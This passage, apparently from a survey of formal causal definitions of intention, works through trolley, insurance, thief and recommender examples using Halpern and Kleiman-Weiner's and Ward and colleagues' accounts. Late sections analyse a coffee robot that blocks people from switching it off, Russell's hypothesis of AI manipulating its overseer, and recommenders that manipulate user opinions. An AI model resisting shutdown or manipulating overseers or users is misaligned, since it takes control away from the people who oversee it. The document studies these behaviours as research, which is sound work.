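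The formula for F has a flaw that these examples don't reveal. Its result can depend on where the modeller puts zero on the utility scale, which shouldn't affect what the agent foresees. Suppose the lever works with a probability of 0.9, each death has a utility of −1, and pulling costs nothing. If the agent pulls the lever, the outcome in which it works scores −1 × 0.9 = −0.9, and the one in which it jams scores −5 × 0.1 = −0.5. The "best foreseen outcome" is therefore that the lever jams and five people die. If we add 6 to every utility, which changes none of the agent's choices, the scores become 4.5 and 0.1, and the best foreseen outcome is that the lever works.

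Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds the instruction to remove nodes ambiguous because it doesn't specify how the nodes that depended on a removed one should behave. Ashton instead keeps every node in the diagram, rules out the foreseen value of one node at a time, and checks whether the agent's best policy changes. But testing nodes individually causes a different problem, which Ashton illustrates with a man who bombs his own plane to collect on two insurance policies. He would do it for either payout alone, so neither counts as intended under this test.

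### Intending an action

The 2018 definitions by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use causal models instead. They also average over all the settings the agent considers possible, so they don't need to single out one outcome in advance. According to the paper, the two approaches agree on the standard examples.

The first definition concerns the action itself. An agent intended action a in a given setting if

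1. it did a in that setting,
2. it had at least one other action available, and
3. no available action had a higher expected utility than a, given its epistemic state.

Because of the second condition, a person with epilepsy doesn't intend to have a seizure. Someone who obeys a gunman acts intentionally only if the model includes refusing, and being shot, as an option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also apply this condition to a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber holding a rope that supports his companion realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. They argue that he had no alternative at that moment, so he didn't let go intentionally, although he might have chosen to let go if he had stayed calm.

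The third condition handles a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle, so running him over had a lower expected utility than not doing so. Louis therefore did not intend the action that killed his uncle, even though he wanted him dead.

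The third condition also counts some actions as unintended even though they are not accidents. Under this condition, a planning program that stops its search early and carries out the second-best plan does not intend to carry it out, and a person who gives in to temptation against their better judgment does not intend to give in. If people choose options with probability proportional to expected utility, as Hammond and Belle assumed, many of their ordinary choices are unintended.

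### Intending to affect a variable

The second definition identifies which variables the agent was trying to influence. Roughly, if some other action would be at least as good once a variable is fixed at the value the agent's action would give it, then the agent needed its action only for the effect on that variable.

To write this out, let EU(a) be the expected utility of a. Let EU(a′, O′ as under a) be the expected utility of doing a′ instead, while an intervention gives the variables in O′ the values they would have had under a. This is done separately for each setting that the agent considers possible. The reference set, REF(a), contains the alternative actions with which a is compared. An agent intends to affect the variables O by doing a if there is a set O′ that includes all of O and meets two conditions:

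(a) EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O′ as under a) for at least one a′ in REF(a)

(b) no smaller part of O′ satisfies (a)

In the basic trolley case, suppose the agent loses 5 units of utility if the five die, 1 if the one man dies and 0.1 for the effort of pulling the lever. The lever is certain to work, so pulling it has a utility of −1.1. The only alternative is not to pull it.

| Outcomes fixed as if the agent had pulled | Utility of not pulling | At least −1.1? |
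|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | No |
| The five live | 0 | Yes |
| The one dies | −5 − 1 = −6 | No |
| The five live and the one dies | −1 | Yes |

If the five are going to live anyway, the agent would rather leave the lever alone, so it intends to affect whether they live. If the man is going to die anyway, the agent still prefers to pull. Fixing both outcomes would also stop it from pulling, but the set of both outcomes fails condition (b) because fixing the survival of the five is enough on its own. The agent therefore doesn't intend to affect whether the man dies.

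A small change to the story reverses the second verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suppose that the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. With a further loss of 10 if those ten die, not pulling has a utility of −15, while pulling still has one of −1.1. If the five are safe anyway, not pulling costs 10, because the bomber lives and the ten die. If the bomber dies anyway, not pulling costs 6. Neither is enough to change the agent's choice. But if both are fixed, not pulling costs only 1, slightly less than pulling. The agent now intends both to save the five and to kill the man. (How the loop variant comes out depends on how finely the model describes what happens to the man.)

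A story about another Louis shows why the definition allows a larger set O′. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is going to have lunch with a woman called Sibella. Louis gains 100 if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he himself goes to jail. Suppose he is sure he won't be caught. If Rufus were going to die anyway, staying at home would be worth 100 to Louis, the same as planting the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Sibella's death makes no difference to him, and he doesn't intend it.

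Now suppose that Louis gains 50 from each death. If Rufus were certain to have a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, because two deaths are worth 100 to him and one is worth 50. He would also plant it if only Sibella were certain to die. A test that fixed one variable at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither death. The definition avoids this by fixing both together, which makes staying at home worth 100 as well. Fixing either death alone is not enough, so the set is minimal and Louis intends to affect both.

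The same problem defeats the but-for test for causation when two causes are each enough to bring about an effect. As in the definition of actual cause, a minimality condition excludes anything irrelevant, here Sibella's death in the first version of the story. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that the 2015 and 2018 accounts always treat side effects as unintended, which criminal law does not.

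### Intending a particular outcome

Intending to affect a variable is not the same as intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon operates on a patient who will otherwise die of lung cancer. The operation has a 0.3 chance of curing the patient, and the surgeon assigns a utility of 10 to a cure and −1 to operating. The expected utility of operating is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, and that of not operating is 0. If the patient had the same chance of recovery without the operation, not operating would have an expected utility of 3, and the surgeon would not operate. The surgeon therefore intends to affect whether the patient lives. But if the patient dies during the operation, nobody would say that the surgeon intended the death.

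The third definition adds what is missing. An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if

1. it intends to affect O by doing a,
2. it thinks there is some chance that a will lead to O = o, and
3. of all the values of O that it thinks a could lead to, o gives the highest expected utility when O is fixed at that value.

The surgeon thinks the operation could lead to either death or a cure. A cure is better, so it is the only outcome the surgeon intends. In the trolley case, the lever is certain to work and the five can survive only if the agent pulls it, so the agent intends their survival.

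### Which alternatives count

The 2015 definition in effect compares an action with every alternative, since it asks whether the optimal policy would change. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced reference sets because of cases like that of Daniel, a philanthropist who cares equally about schools and health clinics. Program 1 would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and program 2 would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either program has an overhead of 1, so program 1 is worth 8, program 2 is worth 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses program 1.

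| Outcomes fixed as under program 1 | Program 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 9 |

If both alternatives are in the reference set, fixing the schools is enough to make Daniel switch to program 2, which would then be worth 9. No minimal set includes the clinics, so he intends to support only the schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, fixing either the schools or the clinics alone is not enough to make him switch, but if both are fixed, doing nothing is worth 9 to him. He then intends to support both, the answer Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want.

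Doing nothing isn't always the right comparison either. In another of their examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to the agent, and a rescue subtracts 1 for time and trouble. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin the agent's new shoes, a loss of 10.5. Saving the two is worth 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5 and saving George is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent saves George.

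Compared with doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George. It doesn't intend to protect its shoes, because doing nothing wouldn't have ruined them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the agent also intended to protect its shoes, and they get this result by adding the more moral option, saving Tom and Jim, to the reference set. If the shoes were safe in any case, saving the two would be worth 19, and the agent would do that instead. It still doesn't intend Tom and Jim to die, because if their deaths were certain, trying to rescue them would only ruin its shoes and waste effort.

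Adding an action to the reference set can therefore create an intention, as with the shoes, or remove one, as with Daniel's clinics. Removing one is more troubling when the outcome is a crime. Suppose that the second Louis, who gains 50 from each death, could also have poisoned only Rufus. If this option is in the reference set, fixing Sibella's death makes the poison as good as the bomb, since either way both die and Louis gains 100. Fixing Rufus's death does not, because without the bomb Sibella would live. Louis would then count as intending to kill Sibella but not Rufus, although he wanted both dead equally and planted the bomb to kill them both.

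Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the complaint that reference sets leave room for ad hoc choices, and reply that there are principled reasons for using a small set. People often compare what they are doing with doing nothing, or with what everyone expects of them. An action may also belong in the set because it is appropriate from some point of view, such as the cheapest for the agent or the best for society. Ashton finds reference sets practical and intuitive, since in most cases one can just compare acting with not acting.

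A choice between two jobs illustrates the role of expectations. Both jobs pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to the agent, and working is worth −1. The first job would also impress the agent's girlfriend (worth 3), and the second would please its parents (worth 2). The agent takes the first. If its choice is compared with not working, the agent intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If its choice is compared with taking the second job, as everyone expected, it intends only to impress her, because it would have earned the money anyway.

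Both answers make sense, because one explains why the agent took a job at all and the other explains why it took this one. People ask both questions, so it isn't a fault that the definition can be used to answer either. But a court usually wants to know whether the defendant intended the harm, and this defence of the definition works less well there. It gives reasons for including certain actions in the set, but doesn't settle what to do when different sets give different answers. Two investigators could agree completely about what an agent believed and wanted and still disagree about what it intended. In the shoes example, the agent's intentions even depend on which of its options other people consider moral. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right, as they do about causation.

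For a planning program, the least arbitrary reference set seems to be the plans it actually evaluated. But a thorough program evaluates all its options, so the reference set would include all of them, and comparing against every option gives the wrong result in Daniel's case.

Reference sets also allow an agent to intend an outcome without intending the action that brings it about. Suppose Daniel picks program 2 by mistake. It is worth less than program 1, so by the first definition he didn't intend to choose it. Yet compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics by choosing it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reason that because Chisholm's driver didn't intend to run over the pedestrian, he didn't intend his uncle's death, but the definitions contain no rule that allows this inference.

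### Utilities for things that cannot happen

The definition requires a utility even for the impossible situations that interventions create. In the trolley case, the utility of 0 is for a world in which nobody pulls the lever, the trolley stays on the main track, and the five people on that track survive.

Ashton asks whether the man who bombs his plane should get the utility of an insurance payout in the impossible situation where he is paid but the plane never exploded. Suppose there is now only one policy, the payout is worth 100 to him, and a day spent shopping instead is worth 1. If we ignore the passengers for simplicity, planting the bomb is worth 100. If the payout would be worth just as much to him without an explosion, going shopping with the payout fixed is worth 101, so he intends to affect whether he is paid.

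But suppose the modeller assigns a utility of 0 to a payout without an explosion, because no insurer would make one. Going shopping with the payout fixed is then worth only 1, so the payout fails the test. The explosion still passes, because if an intervention makes the plane explode, the payout follows from the equations as usual and going shopping is worth 101. Since fixing the explosion is enough, no minimal set contains the payout. The definition therefore implies that a man who blew up a plane for the money intended the explosion but not the money.

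Most people would say that the first utility function is the right one, since he would be delighted to receive the money with his plane intact. This is harder to say of a machine whose designers scored only the results it could achieve. Its behaviour need not depend on the score of an impossible result, so whoever builds the model has to choose the utility function. Ashton suspects that a utility function of this kind may contain information about causes as well as preferences.

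Influence diagrams reduce the difficulty, and Ashton considers their treatment of utility more natural. The payout has its own utility node, which contributes 100 whether or not the plane explodes. This works only if the agent's utility is a sum of separate parts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose studying versions of the definitions that use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. That would relax the assumption about the agent's beliefs, but it would not supply the missing utilities.

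### The cost of computing intentions

Checking whether an agent intended an action takes time polynomial in the number of settings and actions, as does computing the degree of blameworthiness. Checking whether the agent intended an outcome is harder, because it requires finding a suitable set of variables and then ruling out every smaller subset of it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which would make it as hard as any problem in that class. The class contains problems of the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, some condition holds?" Computer scientists generally believe its hardest problems are harder than any in the class NP. Deciding whether an action is part of an actual cause is complete for the same class.

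They don't think this rules out using the definition, because in practice only a few outcomes determine an agent's utility. If no relevant set has more than k variables, the time needed grows as a polynomial of degree k in the number of variables. With 100 outcome variables, for example, there are more than 10³⁰ possible sets, but only 166,750 have between one and three members, few enough for a computer to check.

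The reply is reasonable for an agent with a short list of goals, but even with few outcomes, each check can still be difficult because it requires expected utilities, which are sums over all the settings the agent considers possible. Thirty independent yes-or-no uncertainties already produce more than a billion settings. Small reference sets reduce the number of alternatives, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give this as one reason for using them.

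The number of alternatives grows quickly if they are strategies instead of single actions. An agent that could face any of ten situations, with two actions available in each, has 1,024 strategies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which fits these definitions into models of several interacting agents, suggests extending the definitions to strategies and coalitions.

### Lottery tickets and long shots

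The requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible works well for the surgeon, who faces only two outcomes, but less well when there are many. Under the definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5,000,000 intends to win $5,000,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner agree that this sounds strange, and say that the definition matches ordinary usage best when an action's effects are certain or nearly so. In other cases, they say, people tend to use "hopes" instead of "intends", as when a doctor whose operation has a 30 percent chance of success hopes to cure the patient.

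This may be a fair description of how people talk, but turning it into a rule about intention would be risky. Ashton cites an example from the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler, in which an assassin shoots at someone from so far away that he expects to miss. If he happens to kill his target, he should still count as having intended to, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. The formal definition correctly counts the death as intended, because it is the best result the assassin thinks possible and its low probability doesn't matter. A rule that reclassified unlikely aims as mere hopes would not count it as intended.

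The more serious problem is with outcomes that are good but not the best. Suppose a thief breaks into a safe, believing it holds either $1,000 or $1,000,000. If the model has a variable for the amount stolen, the thief intends only the value $1,000,000. If the safe holds $1,000, he takes the money without having intended to steal that amount, although he would have broken in for either sum.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest a solution in their discussion of hoping. Someone who buys a lottery ticket might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and a doctor with a remission of ten years, so it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes. They don't say how good an outcome has to be. A modeller could also describe the theft with a yes-or-no variable for whether the thief takes any money, in which case he intends to take some. But this works only if the modeller already knows which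 differences between outcomes matter to the thief. Ward and colleagues object that the best-outcome requirement can select an outcome the agent has no influence over and miss the one that was its reason for acting.

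## Intention as the outcome that gave the reason to act

Ward and colleagues drop the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one the agent thinks possible. They still hold an outcome fixed and check whether the agent would act differently, but they use this test to find which outcomes gave the agent its reason to act, and in which circumstances.

The definition builds up in three steps. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be at least as good for it, were that other action guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the payout is worth 100 to him and the garage 60, lighting the fire gains him 40 and leaving the garage alone gains him nothing. If the insurer would pay either way, leaving the garage alone would gain him 100, so he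 intends to collect the money. If the car would burn either way, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing and he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he is sure it will burn.

This version fails when an agent has more reasons than it needs. A donor gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and likes the tax deduction. None of these would be enough on its own. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she doesn't care about. Let each of the three benefits be worth 4 and the donation cost 5, so that giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were going to get one of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 4, and she would still give. The simple version therefore implies that she intends none of them. (If the donation cost 9, she would need all three benefits to make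 it worthwhile, and the simple version would work.)

The next version uses the solution from the 2018 definition, so an outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that together pass the test. If the donor would get any two of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth 8, which is better than 7. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. The newsletter never makes a difference, so it is in no minimal set.

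The last refinement concerns outcomes that an agent wants but gets by luck. A spy in an enemy navy knows where a minefield is and signals to submarines to steer them into it. Sometimes the signal is lost and the submarines pick a direction at random. If they pick the minefield, the spy gets the desired result without bringing it about. The table compares the spy's policy with signalling the safe direction, assuming the signal arrives 80 percent of the time.

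| Setting | Probability | Spy signals the minefield | Spy signals the safe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal arrives | 0.8 | Submarines hit mines | Submarines are safe |
| Signal is lost, submarines turn towards the mines | 0.1 | Submarines hit mines | Submarines hit mines |
| Signal is lost, submarines turn away | 0.1 | Submarines are safe | Submarines are safe |

The spy's policy has a 0.9 chance of success, and the alternative has 0.1. If the submarines were guaranteed to hit the mines whenever the signal arrived, the alternative would also have a 0.9 chance. The guarantee doesn't need to cover the lucky setting, so Ward and colleagues also require the set of settings to be as small as possible. They conclude that the spy intentionally causes the collisions only when the signal gets through.

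### The full definition

The exact definition uses a structural causal influence model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) developed this kind of model from a proposal by the statistician Philip Dawid. It is a causal model with three kinds of variables: chance events, decisions and utilities. Every variable has an equation except the decisions. The agent supplies those equations by choosing a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and the result is an ordinary causal model. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utility variables. When Ward and colleagues assess what an agent intends, they use a model of the world as the agent believes it to be.

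They also need a new kind of intervention, called a contextual intervention, which fixes a variable in some settings and leaves its usual equation in place in the others. In the spy's case, it would send the submarines into the minefield whenever the signal arrived and, whenever the signal was lost, let them go wherever they would have gone anyway.

Let π be the agent's policy and REF(π) the reference set of policies with which it is compared. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if

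1. there is a set of variables Y that includes all of O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y, such that e is among the settings chosen for every variable in O,
2. for some policy π̂ in REF(π), EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with each variable in Y fixed, in its chosen settings, at the value it would have under π), and
3. no smaller set of variables, and no smaller set of settings for any of them, satisfies condition 2.

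Ward and colleagues call condition 3 subset-minimality. It excludes the newsletter by keeping the set of variables small, and it excludes the lucky collisions by keeping the sets of settings small. Each variable has its own set of settings because an agent may pursue different outcomes in different circumstances.

The definition gives the right answer for a surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation, and it does so without ranking the outcomes. If the patient dies during the operation, he would also have died without it. Fixing his death in that setting doesn't make withholding the operation more attractive, so minimality removes it. If he survives, the surgeon intentionally caused his survival.

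### The sleeping user

Ward and colleagues illustrate their two objections to the best-outcome requirement with a recommender, a program that chooses what to show a user and gains utility from viewing time. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. It can show comedy, drama, or addictive content that every user watches, and it chooses the addictive content. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender can't influence this outcome, but it is the one that gives it the most utility.

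Suppose the user is an awake comedy fan with probability 0.4, an awake drama fan with probability 0.4, and asleep with probability 0.2. An awake user watches for one hour or not at all, and the app runs for three hours if the user is asleep. With one unit of utility per hour, the addictive policy has an expected utility of 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4. The alternative policy shows each user the genre they don't like. It gets viewing time only when the user is asleep, so its expected utility is 0.6.

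| Settings in which viewing time is fixed as under the addictive policy | Value of the alternative | At least 1.4? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | No |
| User is asleep | 0.6 | No |
| Comedy fan is awake | 1.0 | No |
| Comedy fan or drama fan is awake | 1.4 | Yes |
| All | 1.4 | Yes, but not minimal |

The recommender therefore intentionally causes people who are awake to watch for an hour, but doesn't intentionally cause the three hours of viewing it gets from people who are asleep.

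The 2018 definition gives the opposite result. The recommender intends to affect viewing time, since it would have no reason to prefer the addictive content if viewing time were fixed. Under this definition, the intended outcome is the best value that viewing time could take, which is three hours. So the recommender intends three hours of viewing, which only a sleeping user can provide, and not the one hour for which it chose the content. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable in the 2018 sense, then there is at least one setting in which it intentionally causes that variable's outcome under their definition.

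The example depends partly on how the modeller describes viewing. If the variable recorded only whether the app was playing, the 2018 definition would imply that the recommender intended the app to play, which is reasonable. But the definition would still not distinguish viewing that the recommender brought about from viewing it got by luck.

The choice of reference set matters here as well. The helpful policy of showing each user the genre they like is also worth 1.4, even without fixing any outcome. The recommender therefore has no reason to choose addictive content over that policy, and under the definition it intends no outcome. This is a fair answer to why it chose addictive content over helpful content, but an investigator who wanted to know whether it meant to keep people watching would have to leave the helpful policy out of the reference set.

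Dropping the best-outcome requirement also helps with the thief who breaks into a safe, though not in every case. Suppose he thinks the safe is equally likely to hold $1,000 or $1,000,000, and considers the effort and risk of breaking in equivalent to losing $200. Breaking in is then worth $500,300 to him on average. If he were guaranteed the million whenever the safe held it, staying at home would be worth $500,000, so he would still break in. He would stay at home only if he were guaranteed the smaller sum as well, so he intends to take whichever sum he finds.

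If the effort and risk cost the thief the equivalent of $800 instead, breaking in is worth $499,700 to him. Guaranteeing the million is now enough to keep him at home, so minimality removes the setting where the safe holds $1,000. Under the definition, a thief who opens the safe and finds $1,000 has not intentionally caused himself to get it, even though he would have broken in for a certain $1,000. The definition can leave out a setting whenever the agent's expected gain from it (here 0.5 × $1,000 = $500) is no more than the cost of acting, which is a strange reason to call the smaller theft unintended.

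### Intending an outcome and causing it

In an agent's own model, its decision is an actual cause of everything it intentionally causes. The proof of this theorem is short. Suppose the agent's policy and the alternative led to the same outcome in a particular setting. Fixing the outcome there would make no difference, so minimality would remove the setting. In every remaining setting, the alternative would have led to a different outcome, so the decision was a cause. An agent therefore can't intentionally cause an outcome that would have been the same whatever it did, which is why the recommender doesn't intentionally cause the outcome in the case of the sleeping user.

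The definition also relies on the agent's own model in the case of Louis, Chisholm's agitated driver, who wants to kill his uncle and runs over a pedestrian without knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle. In Louis's model they are two different people, so the pedestrian's death doesn't further his aim, and he didn't intend it.

The law on attempted crimes gives some support to this approach. Ashton notes that under the UK's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of attempting an impossible crime, such as murdering someone who is already dead. The court judges intention by the facts as the person believed them to be. If the would-be murderer shoots the victim, then in his model the victim is alive and the shot kills him, so the theorem is satisfied even though the shot killed nobody.

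An assassin who fires and misses has not caused a death in the setting where he misses, even in his own model. To find his intention, one has to look at the other settings he thought possible, in which the shot hits. Ward and colleagues hold that intention doesn't depend on success. This is correct if an agent's intentions include what it would have intentionally caused in any setting it considered possible, but not if one considers only the actual setting.

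The theorem has a less welcome consequence when someone causes a harm that would have happened anyway. In Frankfurt's example, Jones poisons Smith while Black waits with a backup plan to have Smith killed. Suppose Jones thinks the backup plan has a 0.75 chance of working, and it would in fact have worked. Smith would have died whatever Jones did, so the theorem implies that Jones didn't intentionally cause his death, even though Jones gave him the poison in order to kill him and it did.

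Unlike the Halpern–Pearl test, the definition of intention has no step that holds Black's inaction fixed, and in this case it amounts to the simple but-for test. It therefore treats the spy's lost signal and Jones's poison alike, although the signal had no effect and the poison was fatal. The 2018 definition handles this case better. Under it, Jones intends Smith's death whether or not Black is present, because he would have no reason to poison Smith if Smith were certain to die anyway.

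### Incentives and the path to utility

Everitt and colleagues had a related question about AI systems: which parts of the world would a system gain from influencing? They were concerned with recommenders that might change people's opinions in order to get more clicks. Their answer is the instrumental control incentive. Let X be a variable and d a possible decision. Given what the agent observes, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d satisfies

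E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

On the left, the agent still follows its optimal policy, but X takes the value it would have had under a different decision. If this changes the expected utility, then influence over X matters to the agent's success.

In their example, a recommender can show political or apolitical posts. Suppose a political post gets a click 90 percent of the time, partly because reading it changes the user's opinions, and an apolitical post gets one 50 percent of the time. Suppose also that the political post would get a click only 60 percent of the time if the user's opinions were what they would have been after the apolitical post. Then there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, because the political post's click rate depends on its effect on them.

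Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the program for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase its reward. This works only if the predictions exclude the effect of earlier posts on the user.

One can often check for these incentives without any numbers. If we draw the model as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to a utility variable. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause the outcome of a variable only if the variable is on such a path. They also prove that for any diagram with such a path, there are equations and probabilities under which the agent does intentionally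 cause the outcome.

So the diagram can rule out an intention but can't establish one. Bob's decision leads to the destruction of Alice's car, but no arrow leads from the car to his utility, so he can't have intended to destroy it. If Bob disliked the idea of burning her car, there would be an arrow, and we would need to do the calculation to rule out the intention. An intention to harm is therefore quickest to rule out when the agent doesn't care at all about the harm.

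The same thing happens in the basic trolley case, which also shows how incentives differ from intentions. Pulling the lever is worth −1.1, of which the man's death accounts for −1. If the agent pulled the lever but the man's fate were as it would have been without the pull, the agent would get −0.1. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the man's death, although it doesn't intend the death. Ward and colleagues explain that these incentives concern whether an agent would benefit *or suffer* from its control over a variable, whereas intention concerns its reasons for choosing a policy.

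Everitt and colleagues consider the 2015 definition of intention, which is based on removing nodes from influence diagrams, more refined than their own concept because it includes only the nodes that determine the best policy. However, they also find it not formal enough and doubt that it applies to every diagram.

### Means as well as ends

An agent usually has to bring about other things before it gets what it wants. Ashton lists "means-end consistency" among the requirements for a legal definition of intent, meaning that an agent that intends a result also intends any intermediate results it must bring about first. A separate clause in Ashton's definitions covers results that the agent's actions cause and that are necessary for an end it intends. English criminal lawyers treat such means the same way as the end itself.

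Ward and colleagues' definition covers means as well as ends without a separate clause. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before the coffee is ready. The robot intends each of these steps because, if any one of them were going to happen anyway, it could skip that step and still deliver the coffee.

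This also works if the only alternative in the reference set is standing still. Fixing all three steps would produce coffee, but fixing fewer, such as the beans alone, would not. The three steps therefore form a minimal set, and the robot intends them all. The coffee forms another minimal set by itself, and an outcome is intended if it belongs to at least one such set.

The step that matters most for safety is the robot's resistance to being switched off. If the coffee is worth 10, the chance that someone reaches for the switch is 0.3, and blocking them subtracts 1, then a policy of blocking is worth 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 and a policy of giving way is worth 7. If the robot were guaranteed to stay on whenever someone reached for the switch, giving way would be worth 10, more than blocking. The robot therefore intends to keep itself running in the settings where someone reaches for the switch. In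 the other settings it stays on under either policy, so it has no such intention.

The robot's utility in this example depends only on coffee and effort, so staying switched on is what AI safety researchers call an instrumental goal, one it pursues only as a means to another. Everitt and colleagues mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective or its human overseer to obtain reward, and they interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the objective or on the overseer's behaviour. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a system that manipulated its overseer to obtain reward would have done so intentionally, even if nobody had designed it to. But if the coffee robot sprained someone's wrist while blocking the switch, the injury would be an unintended side effect, because the robot would still have blocked the switch if the sprain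 had been certain to happen whatever it did.

Ward and colleagues' counterfactual test also covers means that the agent didn't need. For example, a burglar might break a window to get inside when he could have used the door. Ashton's requirement doesn't clearly apply, because it mentions only necessary intermediate results and the broken window wasn't necessary. Under the counterfactual test, the burglar intended to break the window, because if it were going to be broken anyway, he could climb in without breaking it himself.

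Ward and colleagues set out to capture only direct intent, in which the agent acts for the sake of the outcome. Their definition therefore leaves out another of Ashton's requirements, that side effects count as intended in law if they were extremely likely.

### What the definition assumes

Every variable must have a finite number of possible values, so time and money have to be divided into steps. This is rarely a problem in itself, but the definition also requires a search through sets of settings, and the number of sets grows quickly. Twenty settings can form about a million different sets. With three variables that have twenty settings each, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations of sets.

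A more serious limitation is that whoever applies the definition must know the agent's causal model. Everitt and colleagues say that this is easier than it sounds for artificial systems, because many of the causal relationships follow from how the designers built the system and its objective. That is true of the link between clicks and reward, but less true of what a program has learned about the people who click. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, which is based on how an agent's choices change and does not require knowing its utility function.

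Some agents may have no causal model. A model-free reinforcement learning program learns which actions tend to lead to reward without learning to predict their effects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers whether such a program could meet a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. Training makes the program more likely to choose actions that have led to the result, so it arguably acts on something like a belief, though the paper concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far. Ward and colleagues' subjective definition can't settle whether the program has intentions, because applying it requires the agent's model.

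Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, object to representing an agent's choices and goals as variables. They argue that this reduces the agent to one more mechanism, so the model no longer distinguishes a system left to itself from one that somebody is controlling. They also warn that a variable for the agent's intention creates a causal cycle, because it would link the effects of an action back to the action.

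Their alternative pairs two copies of a causal model, one describing what happened and the other what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. The agent's action in the first copy depends on the outcome in the second. In their example, a room is warm in every record, and the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad. A model without an agent can't explain this pattern, but the pattern makes sense if somebody turns on the heater whenever the room would otherwise be cold. Like Ward and colleagues, they rely on the fact that the person would leave the heater off if the room were going to be warm anyway.

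Their objections are stronger against other models than against Ward and colleagues' model, which avoids circularity because it has no variable for intention. The decision also has no equation until the agent chooses a policy, so we can compare the same system under different policies. Compagno and Zennaro's method has the advantage that it can help detect an agent from data, but its basic version assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure. It therefore doesn't cover Louis, who doesn't know that the pedestrian is his uncle, unless that assumption is relaxed, which they suggest is possible.

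*Towards Responsible AI* gives a simpler definition that doesn't use utilities. It treats an intention as a set of states that the agent is trying to reach. An agent with perfect information shows evidence of this intention if its policy maximises the probability of reaching those states. This definition is easier to check, but it doesn't exclude side effects. If the fire is certain to destroy Alice's car, Bob's policy maximises the probability of destroying the car as well as that of the payout.

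Finally, Ward and colleagues allow the agent only a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a policy for a whole task. They argue that this captures an agent's commitment to its future actions, and they leave models with several decisions to future work. A coffee robot that finds the kitchen locked and makes a new plan has made a second decision, and the definition provides no way to relate the intentions behind the two decisions.

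## Intention as commitment to a plan

A coffee robot that finds the kitchen locked and goes to look for a key has changed its plan, but it still intends to make coffee. Michael Bratman built his theory of intention around this kind of persistence in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People can't constantly reconsider everything, so they settle on a rough plan, fill in the details later and stick to it unless something important changes. Rao and Georgeff (1991) explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* that most philosophical theories had reduced intentions to beliefs and desires, whereas Bratman treated them as partial plans the agent is committed to carrying out.

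On this view, an intention has three roles in an agent's thinking. It gives the agent the problem of how to achieve what it intends. It rules out conflicting plans. It also leads the agent to track whether it is succeeding, and the agent tends to try again if it fails. A robot that intends to make coffee has to find a way into the kitchen, can't also plan to take the espresso machine apart, and starts again if it spills the first cup.

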